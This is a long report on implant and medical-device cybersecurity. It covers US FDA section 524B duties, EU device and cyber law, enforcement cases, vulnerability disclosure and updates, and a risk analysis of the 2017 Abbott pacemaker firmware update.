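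Eight days later, the security company Zellic announced a related proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the far more complicated design in most laptops and servers (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). The method therefore seems to carry over to other processors. Implants often use small specialised chips and don't run Linux, so a manufacturer would first need a trustworthy model of its own hardware.

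Proofs could be of large benefit for shared components, such as the Bluetooth and networking software behind the SweynTooth and URGENT/11 vulnerabilities. A proof about one such component would protect all of its users against the kinds of error it covers, including memory errors.

But a proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. A pacemaker that accepts commands from any nearby radio could pass all of these checks, as long as it doesn't crash or misuse its memory and finishes each task normally. No proof will reveal that authentication is missing unless the engineers have stated it as a requirement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have no obvious reason to understate what it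 can do.

The model also leaves out hardware failures, so a proof about software assumes that the chip behaves as described, the battery holds its voltage and the sensor reports the patient's real glucose level. The October proofs cover only test programs that do one thing at a time, while an implant may have to receive radio signals and pace a heart at once.

Hard limits are probably the best part of an implant's software to prove correct first. The code that enforces them can be short, and the requirement is simple. For example, a pump must never deliver more than the set amount in an hour, whatever it receives by radio. An AI model could plausibly write the proof, and a regulator could check it without trusting the manufacturer. A clinician would still have to set the right amount for each patient.

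## Meeting the FDA and EU cybersecurity requirements

After designing and testing an implant, a manufacturer still has to show a regulator that it is secure. US law lists specific security duties, and FDA checks compliance with most of them before the device goes on sale. EU law has a few general clauses on security, and the manufacturer pays an independent organisation to check the device against them. US and EU regulators also publish long, non-binding recommendations.

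### The duties in section 524B

Congress added section 524B to US device law in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to anyone who seeks FDA permission to market a cyber device through one of the usual routes. Pacemakers and defibrillators go through premarket approval, in which FDA reviews evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Many lower-risk devices use a shorter route called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already on sale.

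The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as one that contains software the applicant has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. FDA's guidance on new devices, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), interprets the internet condition broadly enough to include pacemakers, even though they usually exchange data with a bedside unit or a programmer. FDA counts any device with a radio link or a USB port, and even the short-range magnetic link that some programmers use to reach an implant, because a device that can be connected may end up connected. A court might read the statute more narrowly, but a company waiting for approval has little to gain from a legal challenge.

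Section 524B does not cover devices in clinical trials, so it does not yet apply to most brain-computer interfaces. For trials, FDA recommends a shorter set of security documents, including a software bill of materials (SBOM) and a consent form that mentions cybersecurity risks.

The section gives manufacturers three duties and lets FDA add others by regulation. They must give FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, including how they will work with outsiders who report them. They must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems are secure, and make updates available. They must supply an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

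Manufacturers must repair critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside the normal update schedule. They can fix other "known unacceptable" vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, but must justify its length. FDA ties the length mainly to risk, so a connected thermometer could have a longer cycle than a surgical robot, unless an intruder could use the thermometer to get into other equipment.

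FDA also holds that a vulnerability can be unacceptable even when the risk to patients is controlled, which limits the freedom that its 2016 rating grid gave manufacturers. When Biotronik declined to patch the password flaw in its home monitor, it argued that the monitor could not affect treatment. A company making that argument about a device under section 524B would also have to explain why the flaw was acceptable, and showing that it could not harm the heart might not be enough.

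The law only requires manufacturers to make updates available, and patients may get them much later or not at all. FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers record how long each update takes to develop and to reach devices in use, and include the averages in the annual reports they file after premarket approval.

The term "related systems" extends the duty beyond the implant. FDA uses it to cover update servers, other devices and software under the manufacturer's control, and connections to hospital networks. The systems Boston Scientific used to enrol patients in remote monitoring would plausibly count. Its ordering and shipping systems probably would not, although their failure in August 2026 also affected patients.

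### When a submission falls short

The FDA has the most power before a device goes on sale, when the manufacturer still needs its permission. Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers, explains in *FDA cybersecurity guidance* that a submission without the information the statute requires can stall at the first technical screening, before reviewers evaluate the device. Reviewers usually raise other gaps during the full review.

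A complete submission can still fail because the security is weak. FDA gives the example of alarm software for a hospital nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate test data, FDA would probably find that the product was not equivalent to the one already on sale, and the 510(k) would fail. FDA can reject a pacemaker for weak security more directly, because it treats security as part of whether the device is safe and effective.

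FDA's powers are more uneven after a device is sold. A company that fails to maintain secure processes or supply updates commits a prohibited act under US device law, so the government can take it to court. Congress did not make it a prohibited act to neglect the other two duties, the monitoring plan and the software bill of materials (SBOM). FDA can also treat a device as misbranded if its instructions leave out security information that people need to use it safely.

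### The February 2026 guidance

FDA reissued its premarket cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, the day after new quality rules for device manufacturers took effect. It used a category reserved for minor changes and clarifications, according to *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (DLA Piper, 2026). *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency replaced references to the old quality regulation with references to the new one. Companies that had followed the June 2025 version mostly had to reorganise their paperwork.

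The new regulation makes ISO 13485, an international standard, binding on companies that sell devices in the United States. The standard governs the quality system, the procedures a company uses to design, make and correct its products. It requires manufacturers to manage risk, and FDA expects this to include security risks as well as ordinary faults. Manufacturers must also turn what they learn about these risks into design requirements, validate the finished software, control their suppliers and correct problems that emerge after sale.

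For the threat of false sensor readings to an automated insulin pump, for example, the design file should contain a requirement that the pump reject implausible readings, a test showing that it does, and an assessment of the remaining risk. A reviewer should be able to trace the threat to the test and back. *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance*, by the testing and certification organisation NSF, calls this stronger traceability and finds no new technical obligations.

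The FDA wants a security risk assessment separate from the usual safety risk assessment, because manufacturers cannot estimate the likelihood of an attack from past data. It tells them to assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it. If a penetration tester exploits a flaw, manufacturers should expect real attackers to become more capable of exploiting it during the device's life.

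In the guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. The table separates these recommendations from legal requirements.

| Subject | The law requires | FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities after sale | A plan to find and address them, with disclosure procedures | Named staff, sources to watch, regular testing |
| Updates | Regular updates, and urgent ones for critical vulnerabilities | Records of how long repairs take to reach devices |
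| SBOM | A list of components for FDA | A machine-readable list with support dates, also available to users |
| Security of the design | Processes that give reasonable assurance | A threat model, architecture diagrams and several kinds of test |
| Quality system | Risk management, design controls, control of suppliers | A secure development framework, as one way to comply |

The statute requires manufacturers to give the software bill of materials (SBOM) only to FDA. Hospitals need the same list to check whether a newly discovered flaw, like the one in Log4j, affects their implant programmers. To get it, they depend on manufacturers following a recommendation to share it, or on terms they negotiated when they bought the programmers.

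In practice, manufacturers have strong reasons to follow the recommendations in the second column. Blue Goat Cyber describes the guidance as the interpretation FDA reviewers apply, and Bloomberg Government advises companies to check their practices against it even though it is not binding. A manufacturer that departs from it has to persuade a reviewer that its own method works as well, which could take longer than following the recommendation.

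### Implants authorised before March 2023

Section 524B applies only when a company files a premarket submission. It places no duty on the maker of a pacemaker that FDA approved in 2022 and that has not changed since, so FDA may never have received an SBOM or a monitoring plan for it. The company can keep selling that model, and a unit implanted at the end of 2026 with a ten-year battery would still be in use at the end of 2036, almost 14 years after the law took effect.

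Modifications narrow this gap, because section 524B applies to the new submission if a change to the device needs FDA's permission. A new radio feature or encryption method calls for the full set of documents. For a change that is unlikely to affect security, such as a different sterilisation method, FDA asks only for the plan, an SBOM, and a statement of whether the device has critical vulnerabilities and whether the manufacturer has repaired any since the last authorisation. FDA also intends to consider known security problems whatever the change. Models that their makers have stopped developing therefore stay outside section 524B longest, and they are probably also the first to become legacy devices.

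Congress stated that section 524B does not reduce FDA's authority over the security of devices approved earlier, and the quality regulation also covers a manufacturer's older products. FDA can therefore still act on an old implant, but it first has to learn of a problem serious enough to justify action, whereas the maker of a new pacemaker has to show in advance that it can find flaws and supply updates.

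### The EU device rules and notified bodies

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Its Annex I lists the safety and performance requirements that devices must meet, and a few of its clauses concern security:

- Section 17.2 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management, including information security.
- Section 17.4 requires them to set minimum requirements for hardware, networks and IT security, including protection against unauthorised access.
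- Section 18.8 requires a design that protects, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop the device working as intended.
- Section 23.4 requires the instructions to tell users about the minimum IT requirements.

Section 19.4 requires only powered implants to carry a code that identifies the manufacturer and type of device without surgery. The code helps paramedics who do not know which manufacturer's programmer to look for, although the section was not written as a security rule.

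These clauses are binding but short, and "as far as possible" is vague for a device with a sealed battery. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national authorities, added detail in its December 2019 guidance, MDCG 2019-16. The guidance recommends security by design, several layers of protection, and testing and monitoring throughout the product's life. It also recognizes that security that is too restrictive could endanger patients, as could security that is too weak. Like FDA's guidance, it is not binding.

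National authorities have designated around 50 notified bodies to check compliance with the EU requirements. Pacemakers and other powered implants belong to class III, the highest risk class, so a notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and the device's technical file. It then audits the company at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

In the EU, the manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, and two bodies may interpret "as far as possible" differently. FDA has one set of reviewers and a much more detailed list of documents, so a company can better predict what it will have to show. However, the notified body's auditors return every year and can check whether the promised monitoring is taking place.

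Europe also allows implants certified under its previous rules, which date from 1990, to stay on the market until the end of 2027 if the manufacturer meets certain conditions and does not significantly change their design or purpose. Implants already in patients can remain in use after that date.

### How EU cyber and AI laws reach implants

Three other EU laws sound as though they should cover a networked implant, and none of them does so fully.

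| Law | Does it cover a pacemaker? | What it does cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Other connected products, and many components sold separately |
| NIS2 directive | No | Device makers and hospitals as organisations |
| AI Act | Only if AI is part of the device | AI systems, and the developers of general-purpose models |

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for connected products but exempts medical devices. Medtech Insight's *Medical Devices Excluded From EU Cyber Resilience Act Proposals* reported the exemption in the European Commission's draft, and the law adopted in 2024 keeps it. Device manufacturers therefore avoid a second set of rules, but some of their suppliers don't, because the Act covers hardware and software components sold separately. A company selling Bluetooth chips in Europe will have to deal with flaws like SweynTooth under the Act, while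 the pacemaker manufacturer that buys the chips must follow the medical device rules.

The exemption leaves a gap in incident reporting. The device rules require manufacturers to report serious incidents, meaning those that harmed or could have harmed someone's health. ICS, a software company that works for device makers, points out that security incidents can go unreported if they threaten neither patients nor public health.

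NIS2, a directive that member states had to write into national law by October 2024, regulates organisations, including most hospitals and most device manufacturers with at least 50 employees. They have to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, prepare to keep operating during an attack, and report significant incidents. Their senior managers are accountable for this. NIS2 is therefore the EU law that comes closest to addressing the problem the 2026 attacks exposed, in which a company's office systems fail but its implants keep working. Many member states adopted their national laws late, so a manufacturer selling across Europe may face different duties in different countries.

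The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one and a notified body has to assess the device. A defibrillator that used machine learning to decide when to shock would qualify, and its maker would have to protect the model against corrupted training data and misleading inputs. Medical Device Network, a trade news site, reports that the European Commission plans to take medical devices out of the high-risk category and regulate their AI under the medical device rules.

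### The proposed revision of the EU rules

That plan is part of a broader revision. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the rules for medical devices and laboratory tests, with the stated aim of simplifying the rules. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, explains that an official evaluation found unnecessary costs, uncertainty for companies and delays in getting devices to patients.

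Security is one of the few areas where the proposal adds duties. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, it would write cybersecurity explicitly into the general safety and performance requirements. Sections 17 and 18 of Annex I already require information security and protection against unauthorised access, so ICS overstates the change when it describes this as the first time those requirements make manufacturers take cybersecurity into account. An explicit requirement would still leave a notified body less room to treat security as a minor part of a software review.

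The reporting duty is a bigger change. A new Article 87a would require manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, as defined in the Cyber Resilience Act, to national computer security incident response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers could then have to report a break-in at an update server even if nobody had altered an implant, and security specialists would hear of it as well as health authorities. These reports would be better evidence of how often attackers try to reach devices than today's injury reports.

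None of this is law yet. The Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. National health ministers then agreed on their own position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*. Parliament and the ministers still have to settle on one text.

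The ministers adopted that position on 8 December, and the same day TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warned that it would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. TÜV-Verband has a financial interest in keeping these checks, because it represents the German testing organisations that are paid to do them. It proposes reducing scrutiny and costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, instead of lowering the requirements for everyone. The concern is reasonable for implants, because in Europe the notified body is the only outsider that routinely examines a device's security before sale.

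### One pacemaker under both systems

Suppose a company has a new Bluetooth pacemaker that works with a bedside monitor, a phone app, a programmer, and servers that run a clinic portal. The pacemaker contains no AI. It needs premarket approval in the United States and a class III certificate in the EU.

| Part of the file | What FDA's reviewer would expect | What the notified body would expect |
|---|---|---|
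| System description | Diagrams of every connection, from the implant to the servers | A description of the device, its software and its accessories |
| Risk assessment | Separate security and safety assessments, with a threat model | A risk management file that includes information security |
| Components | An SBOM, with support dates and known vulnerabilities | Documentation of the software, with no explicit SBOM clause |
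| Tests | Results for each protection, and the original penetration test report | Evidence that the software works and meets Annex I |
| After sale | A plan for monitoring, disclosure and updates | A surveillance plan and yearly safety reports |
| Information for users | Secure set-up, updates and the end of support | Minimum IT security requirements, and an implant card for the patient |

A company can reuse much of its FDA documentation in Europe, since NSF sees the new US quality rules as closer to what European regulators expect. Reusing European documentation in the US is riskier, because a company could satisfy a notified body without an SBOM in any particular format and then have the FDA put its submission on hold.

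FDA asks for four kinds of architecture diagram, and two of them would take this company the most thought. One traces the full path of an update. FDA's example is a heart-device programmer in a clinic that receives software from the manufacturer's server, partly over networks the manufacturer does not control. The 2018 Medtronic flaw was on that path. The other diagram covers harm to many patients at once. For this pacemaker, it should start from the servers and the programmer, because an intruder in either could affect more than one person.

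Software support dates are likely to cause disagreement, because an implant can outlast the support for its components. If the supplier of the Bluetooth software promises four years of support and the battery lasts ten, the manufacturer has to explain what happens in the other six. The FDA recommends a plan to update or replace the component, and suggests arranging access to its source code, for instance through a copy held by an independent third party.

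The FDA also asks what happens when the manufacturer stops supporting the product, and whether the user can take over the risk. A hospital can put an old monitor on a separate network, but a patient can do very little about an old pacemaker. The manufacturer would therefore be better off promising support for as long as the implants last.

Emergency access is the hardest part of the file to write. FDA's security objectives include both availability and authorisation. Where an unauthenticated command could cause harm, FDA recommends an extra physical signal of intent, such as pressing a switch. An implant has no switch to press, and the nearest substitute is probably equipment held against the chest. The notified body would raise the same question because of the MDCG's warning about excessive restriction. Neither regulator prescribes an answer, so the company would need its own evidence, such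 as a trial in which doctors unfamiliar with the device try to gain access.

### Whether the rules consider attackers who use AI

The FDA's guidance discusses AI as something a device may contain. It makes no recommendations about attackers who use AI, and Annex I of the EU regulation does not mention such attackers. MDCG 2019-16 predates AI agents.

Some of the general rules still cover autonomous AI agents. The FDA tells manufacturers to update their threat models when new threats appear and to assume that flaws become easier to exploit over time. A threat model from early 2025 that assumed skilled attackers were scarce would now be out of date by that standard. In the EU, the "state of the art" changes as the field does, so a notified body can ask for better protection in 2027 than it accepted in 2022 without any change in the law. Under both sets of rules, it is up to the individual reviewer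 to raise the subject of AI agents.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its introductory text lists offensive cyber capabilities among them. These requirements may make a model harder to misuse, but they don't protect a pacemaker from an attacker who has a model without safeguards.

Recent proposals from device regulators concern AI inside products. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reported that the agency plans to prioritize guidance on AI and surgical robots in the 2027 fiscal year. The EU debate over the AI Act is also about which rules should govern a device's own AI.

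Section 524B lets FDA add requirements by regulation without a new act of Congress, so it could make manufacturers show that their protections hold even against an attacker of unlimited skill. Writing a regulation takes years, though. FDA could change its guidance much faster, to recommend that manufacturers rate each weakness twice, once assuming that skilled attackers are scarce and once without that assumption.

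### Enforcement so far

Most enforcement of section 524B is not public, because FDA does not routinely publish the submissions it holds up or rejects. The clearest public action over an implant's security came earlier, in April 2017, when FDA sent Abbott a warning letter after inspecting the St. Jude Medical plant in Sylmar, California. The company had commissioned an outside assessment in 2014 that identified security risks in its heart-device equipment. FDA found that the company had not properly carried those findings into its own risk ratings, and had therefore rated as acceptable some risks that the assessors thought it had not adequately controlled.

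FDA relied on the quality regulation, six years before section 524B took effect. The same approach would work today against the maker of an older implant. The case also shows that inspectors can use a company's own records as evidence against it, such as a penetration test report that the manufacturer paid for but did not act on.

The US government can also use the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for public money. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. In July 2025, the Department of Justice announced that Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle such a case. The government alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company sold federal agencies systems with software vulnerabilities, lacked an adequate security programme, and falsely stated that the software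 met cybersecurity standards. Illumina denied the allegations, and the case was settled without a finding on whether they were true.

The government considered the claims false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines, and it did not allege a breach. The whistleblower, a former Illumina manager, received $1.9 million, about 19% of the total. An engineer at a device company who sees security findings ignored now has a financial reason to report them and, unlike MedSec in 2016, would not need an investor to bet against the company's shares to profit from doing so.

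Such a case would be harder to bring over a pacemaker. Illumina sold directly to federal agencies, whereas a hospital usually buys the implant and then bills Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a false statement must also be material to the government's decision to pay. In 2019, FDA knew about the unprotected radio link in Medtronic's defibrillators and told patients to keep using them, so a court might doubt that Medicare would have refused to pay for them. A company that lied to its customers or to FDA about a flaw nobody else knew of would have a much weaker defence.

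European authorities can restrict or withdraw a device, and a notified body can suspend its certificate. NIS2 adds fines, and for the largest and most critical organisations the maximum must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No European penalty over the security of an implant has attracted comparable attention. Researchers at European universities found several of the flaws in heart devices and their home monitors, so a lack of known flaws is unlikely to be the reason.

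## Handling a newly found vulnerability: disclosure, updates and recalls

US law requires the makers of new cyber devices to supply security updates, but it cannot settle whether a particular vulnerability report is true, or whether the fix is safer for a given patient than the flaw. The fix is nearly always safer for a laptop, but for a pacemaker someone has to compare the two risks.

### Receiving and confirming a report

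Manufacturers learn of vulnerabilities from outside researchers, hospitals, component suppliers and government agencies, and from their own complaint files and returned devices. FDA asks them to adopt a coordinated disclosure policy, under which the finder privately tells the manufacturer or an agency such as CISA, the two sides allow time for a repair or at least for safety advice, and then both publish. The manufacturer should also set a deadline for acknowledging each report. A finder who hears nothing for two months may publish alone or, as MedSec did in 2016, take the findings to an investor.

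AI tools will probably lead to more vulnerability reports, many of them wrong. When AISI had AI models read the source code of its own research platform, only its most experienced engineers could tell the real flaws from the false ones. A device maker has few such engineers, and they may also be the people who would write the fixes. The company could ask researchers to demonstrate a flaw before it investigates, but a nurse who has noticed an odd change in a patient's settings can't do that, so clinics need a separate way to report problems.

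Engineers confirm a report by reproducing the flaw on the bench, and they find out which products share it, including those still in development. They then rate the risk to patients as controlled or uncontrolled, which they can rarely do from the finder's description alone. FDA gives two examples of devices found with an unused communication port left open. In one, another design feature stops anyone from loading unauthorised software through the port, so the risk is controlled and closing the port is routine maintenance. The other device has no such feature, so the risk is uncontrolled and the manufacturer has to treat it as an emergency.

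### The 30-day and 60-day steps

A manufacturer that corrects an uncontrolled risk must normally report the correction to FDA. In its 2016 guidance, FDA offers not to enforce that duty if the company meets four conditions:

- Nobody knows of a death or serious adverse event linked to the vulnerability.
- Within 30 days of learning of it, the company tells customers and users, describes any interim protections and draws up a plan for the repair.
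- Within 60 days of learning of it, the company fixes the flaw, tests the fix and distributes it. Sometimes a lasting safeguard outside the device will do instead.
- The company actively takes part in an organisation that shares information about threats to medical devices, such as Health-ISAC, and sends it the customer notices.

These steps are conditions for a concession on reporting, though people often call them deadlines. A company that needs ten months for a repair has not broken a 60-day rule, but it has to report the correction, and FDA may treat it as a recall. FDA still expects the repair as quickly as possible and may take action if nobody has reduced a device's uncontrolled risk.

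The guidance does not specify whether a company "learns" of a vulnerability when it receives the report or when its engineers confirm it. Counting from receipt is the safer reading, since otherwise a slow investigation would extend the time allowed.

In one FDA example, a researcher finds that an unauthorised person could reprogram a pacemaker or defibrillator. The company rates exploitability as moderate and the risk as uncontrolled, and distributes a tested emergency patch within 60 days. It still has to report the correction to FDA because it doesn't belong to an information-sharing organisation. If a flaw has already contributed to a patient's death or serious injury, the company must report both the correction and the death or injury.

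### When an update needs no prior approval

FDA does not usually review routine security updates before release. An update is routine if it only strengthens security or repairs flaws whose risk to patients is controlled, even if the company sends it to many devices ahead of schedule. The manufacturer generally does not have to report it as a correction, but the maker of a pacemaker or another device with premarket approval should list it in its annual report.

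The exemption has limits. A change that significantly alters a device's design, components or intended use can require a new submission, and FDA warns that some security improvements, such as a new operating system, may affect many other parts of the device. When the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer must determine whether the fix needs FDA review.

Regulators have tended to review repairs to implants before release. FDA approved Abbott's 2017 update before doctors could install it. Medtronic told SecurityWeek that developing and validating its repairs takes significant time and that regulators must review updates before it can distribute them. Any plan to repair implants faster therefore has to allow time for regulatory review.

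### Protecting patients before the repair is ready

A safeguard should not create more risk than the flaw it addresses, and FDA asks manufacturers to consider how much expertise users would need to apply it. In one FDA example, a company notifies hospitals within 30 days and tells them to disconnect a device from their networks. This temporarily makes the risk acceptable, but the device can't stay disconnected permanently, so the company releases a patch within 60 days.

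Implant patients have fewer options, since disconnecting means giving up remote monitoring. In 2019 Medtronic advised patients on looking after their home monitors and checked for unusual activity itself.

An early notice helps most when people can act on it. A hospital that learns of a flaw in a bedside monitor can unplug the monitor that afternoon, but a pacemaker patient may learn only that a flaw exists, and anyone looking for one would learn the same. Regulators therefore describe the type of weakness and its consequences but leave out the technical detail. Leaving out the detail protects patients less well now that AI agents can search for a flaw themselves, but publishing no notice would leave clinics unable to recognise an attack.

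### The 2017 pacemaker update in numbers

The Abbott update was the first of its kind, according to *Pacemaker Incident Provides Important Lessons for Future Device Security Updates* (Black, 2017), and it remains the best documented. The table applies the malfunction rates in the CenterWatch reprint of FDA's notice to all 465,000 American pacemakers and to a quarter of them, the share Abbott later estimated for its devices as a whole.

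| Malfunction | Published rate | Expected if all updated | Expected if a quarter updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old software reloads | 0.161% | 749 | 187 |
| Programmed settings lost | 0.023% | 107 | 27 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 | 3 or 4 |

An incomplete update leaves the patient in mostly the same position as before. Clinic staff can restore lost settings if they printed or saved them first, as the FDA advised. The 14 complete failures are more serious because each of those patients would need a new pacemaker.

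Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports that after two years, doctors worldwide had installed about 406,000 updates on pacemakers and defibrillators, and about 130 (0.032%) had led to complications. Most were discomfort from the backup pacing. About 28 patients had minor harm such as dizziness, roughly one had major harm such as fainting, and about 16 needed further surgery. The surgery rate of 0.004% is close to the 0.003% that the FDA had published for complete failure, although the two categories aren't identical. Abbott collected these figures itself, and clinics may not have reported every dizzy spell, but hospitals usually tell the maker when they replace an implant.

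Few patients took the update. Abbott estimated that about 25% of its active devices had it by September 2019. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received it at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. In January 2022, the Elsevier press release *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* still put uptake at 24% of eligible devices. Either uptake had stalled or the later figure was based on old data.

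Official advice was mild at first. In 2017 FDA asked doctors to discuss the update with patients at their next regular visit. Australian and New Zealand cardiologists graded their notice "Routine", according to CSANZ's *Software upgrade info* (2017), which put the number of affected devices there at 20,000 to 30,000. At the published rate, fewer than one of those devices would have failed completely. Advice on defibrillators was firmer in April 2018, when FDA recommended the update for all eligible patients, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA announces firmware update for certain Abbott cardiac devices* (2018). That update also dealt with a dangerous battery fault, so patients could benefit from it even without an attack.

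### The break-even point

Let *u* be the chance that the update seriously harms a patient, and *a* the chance per year that an attacker seriously harms a patient who has not had it. If the pacemaker will last another *T* years and the update blocks the attack completely, a patient who declines it faces a total risk of about *a* × *T*. The two risks are equal when

*a* = *u* / *T*

If *u* is the 0.003% chance of complete failure and *T* is five years, the break-even rate is one successful attack per 167,000 patients a year. Among 465,000 patients, that is 2.8 attacks a year, or 14 over the five years, equal to the expected number of failures. If their pacemakers all had ten years left, the break-even rate would be 1.4 attacks a year, and with one year left it would be 14. This supports the FDA's advice to consider the age of the device.

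However, a successful attack is worse than a failed update, because a clinician is there to help when a pacemaker fails during an update, and someone attacked at home has no such help. For patients who depend on constant pacing, FDA suggested doing the update where temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker were available. Suppose that one failed update in 20 is fatal and one successful attack in two is fatal. If we compare deaths, the break-even rate falls to a tenth of its former value, about one attack every three and a half years.

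If attacks become likelier, the break-even point stays put and the estimate of *a* moves towards it or past it:

| Successful attacks a year | Total over five years | Better choice if the harms count equally | Better choice if a clinic failure counts a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 1 | 5 | Leave alone | Update |
| 10 | 50 | Update | Update |

If an assessor in 2017 expected one attack a decade, attacks would have to become 28 times likelier before the update's benefits outweighed its risks with all harms weighted equally, but only about three times likelier when counting deaths. If only one would-be attacker in 200 has the necessary skill, an AI agent that gave it to the rest would make attacks about 200 times likelier, well past both thresholds. Nobody has shown that an agent can do this for an implant's radio link.

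If three-quarters of the American pacemakers stayed on the old software after 2017, they ran for roughly 1.5 million patient-years over the next five years. With no known attacks in that time, the true attack rate would be below about one per 500,000 patients a year, with 95% confidence, provided that investigators would have recognised every attack. That limit is below the break-even point on equal weights, so patients who declined the update made a defensible choice. But it is above the break-even point for deaths, about one in 1.7 million, so the record can't settle the matter on that measure.

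The formula omits a patient's option to decline now and accept later, which makes waiting more attractive, but only if clinics could see several hundred thousand people quickly once attacks began. It also omits the harm that old software can do without an attacker. The Elsevier release describes a case reported by Qian, Channels and colleagues in which a woman received two shocks from an Abbott defibrillator. Her home monitor had the security patch but her implant did not. The implant had switched to generic backup settings, which probably led it to shock her for a fast rhythm that did not need a shock. Almost 75% of the affected defibrillators had the same mixture of new and old software.

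It was the first reported case, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. But if such events seriously harmed even one defibrillator patient in 33,000, that would equal a 0.003% risk from the update, even without any attacks. Manufacturers that repair a system in stages should therefore test the half-repaired state as carefully as the finished one, because many patients may stay in it for years.

### Update, disable, replace or leave alone

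The best response to a flaw can differ between an implant and a pump worn on the body, mainly because replacing an implant takes surgery.

| Choice | Implant | External insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Usually a clinic visit, with a very small risk of failure | Possible without surgery, if the pump accepts updates |
| Disable a function | Ends or limits remote monitoring | May end automated dosing; the wearer can dose by hand |
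| Replace | Surgery, with its complications | New equipment and training |
| Leave alone and monitor | Relies on the clinic and the manufacturer noticing a problem | Relies on the wearer checking glucose |

At the 1% complication rate used in the 2019 defibrillator calculation, replacing all 465,000 pacemakers would seriously harm about 4,650 people. To prevent as much harm as it caused, replacement would have to stop 930 successful attacks a year for five years, more than 300 times the number for the update. Replacing an implant makes sense only if its battery is nearly empty or attacks are already under way.

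Disabling the radio, the fallback in 2018 for defibrillators that couldn't accept the update, can deprive patients of the benefits of remote monitoring. In the trial that counted needless shocks, remote monitoring spared about 54 people per 1,000 from them over 27 months. Disabling the radio might not lose all of that benefit, but the loss would probably exceed any plausible risk of attack from close range. The loss may be smaller for a patient whose defibrillator has delivered no alerts or treatment in years.

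Leaving a vulnerable implant as it is is a viable option if somebody monitors it. At each visit, the clinic can compare the implant's settings with the last ones a doctor approved, which would reveal an unauthorised change or an ordinary mistake. The FDA gave Medtronic patients essentially this advice in 2019.

For pumps, replacement is the first choice rather than a last resort, as in the 2019 MiniMed recall. The same is true of some hospital equipment. According to FDA, the manufacturer Fresenius Kabi estimated in 2021 that about 1,200 of its infusion pumps needed hardware changes, and hospitals had to rely on temporary protections until the replacements came.

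Some people with diabetes have deliberately kept older pumps that don't check who sends them commands. The missing check allowed owners to build automated dosing systems at home, using equipment the manufacturer did not supply, before companies sold many such systems. To these users, a free replacement that blocks such equipment is a worse pump. They may be right about their own risk, since high and low glucose endanger them daily and no one is known to have attacked a pump.

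Several companies now sell automated systems, so users give up less by switching than they did in 2019. Attacks also take less effort than they did then, which weakens the assumption that nobody would bother. A clinic that demands the old pump back may lose contact with the patient. It would do better to ask what the current system does for them, discuss the commercial alternatives, and make sure that anyone who keeps the old pump has a separate glucose alarm, a tight limit on the largest dose and a plan for when the pump wears out. Regulators should not assume that a recalled pump is no longer in use.

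### Telling clinicians and patients

The first notice should describe the flaw and its possible effects, list any protections, and say that the company is working on a repair. FDA's 2021 paper on communication reports that the agency's patient committee wanted clear, consistent messages that identify when patients need to act. A patient who reads that their pacemaker has a security flaw needs to know whether to call the clinic today, mention it at the next visit or do nothing.

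Clinicians need more information than patients do, and they need it first, because patients will call them with questions. The notice for the 2017 update gave cardiologists the failure rates, identified the patients most at risk from the update and explained how to prepare the room. It described the risk of attack only in words, so doctors had no estimate to weigh against the risk of updating. Since no harm from an attack was known, many probably treated that risk as zero.

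A consent conversation about security also goes out of date. Thompson, Sweet and colleagues point out in *Beyond Clinical Risk*, a 2026 experiment with 2,666 people, that patients have to weigh abstract, changing threats against concrete clinical benefits. The risk of attack can change in a month, while the risk of a perforated heart stays much the same from year to year. If a patient declined an update in 2019 for reasons that no longer hold, the clinic should raise it again, which it can only do if it recorded the refusal.

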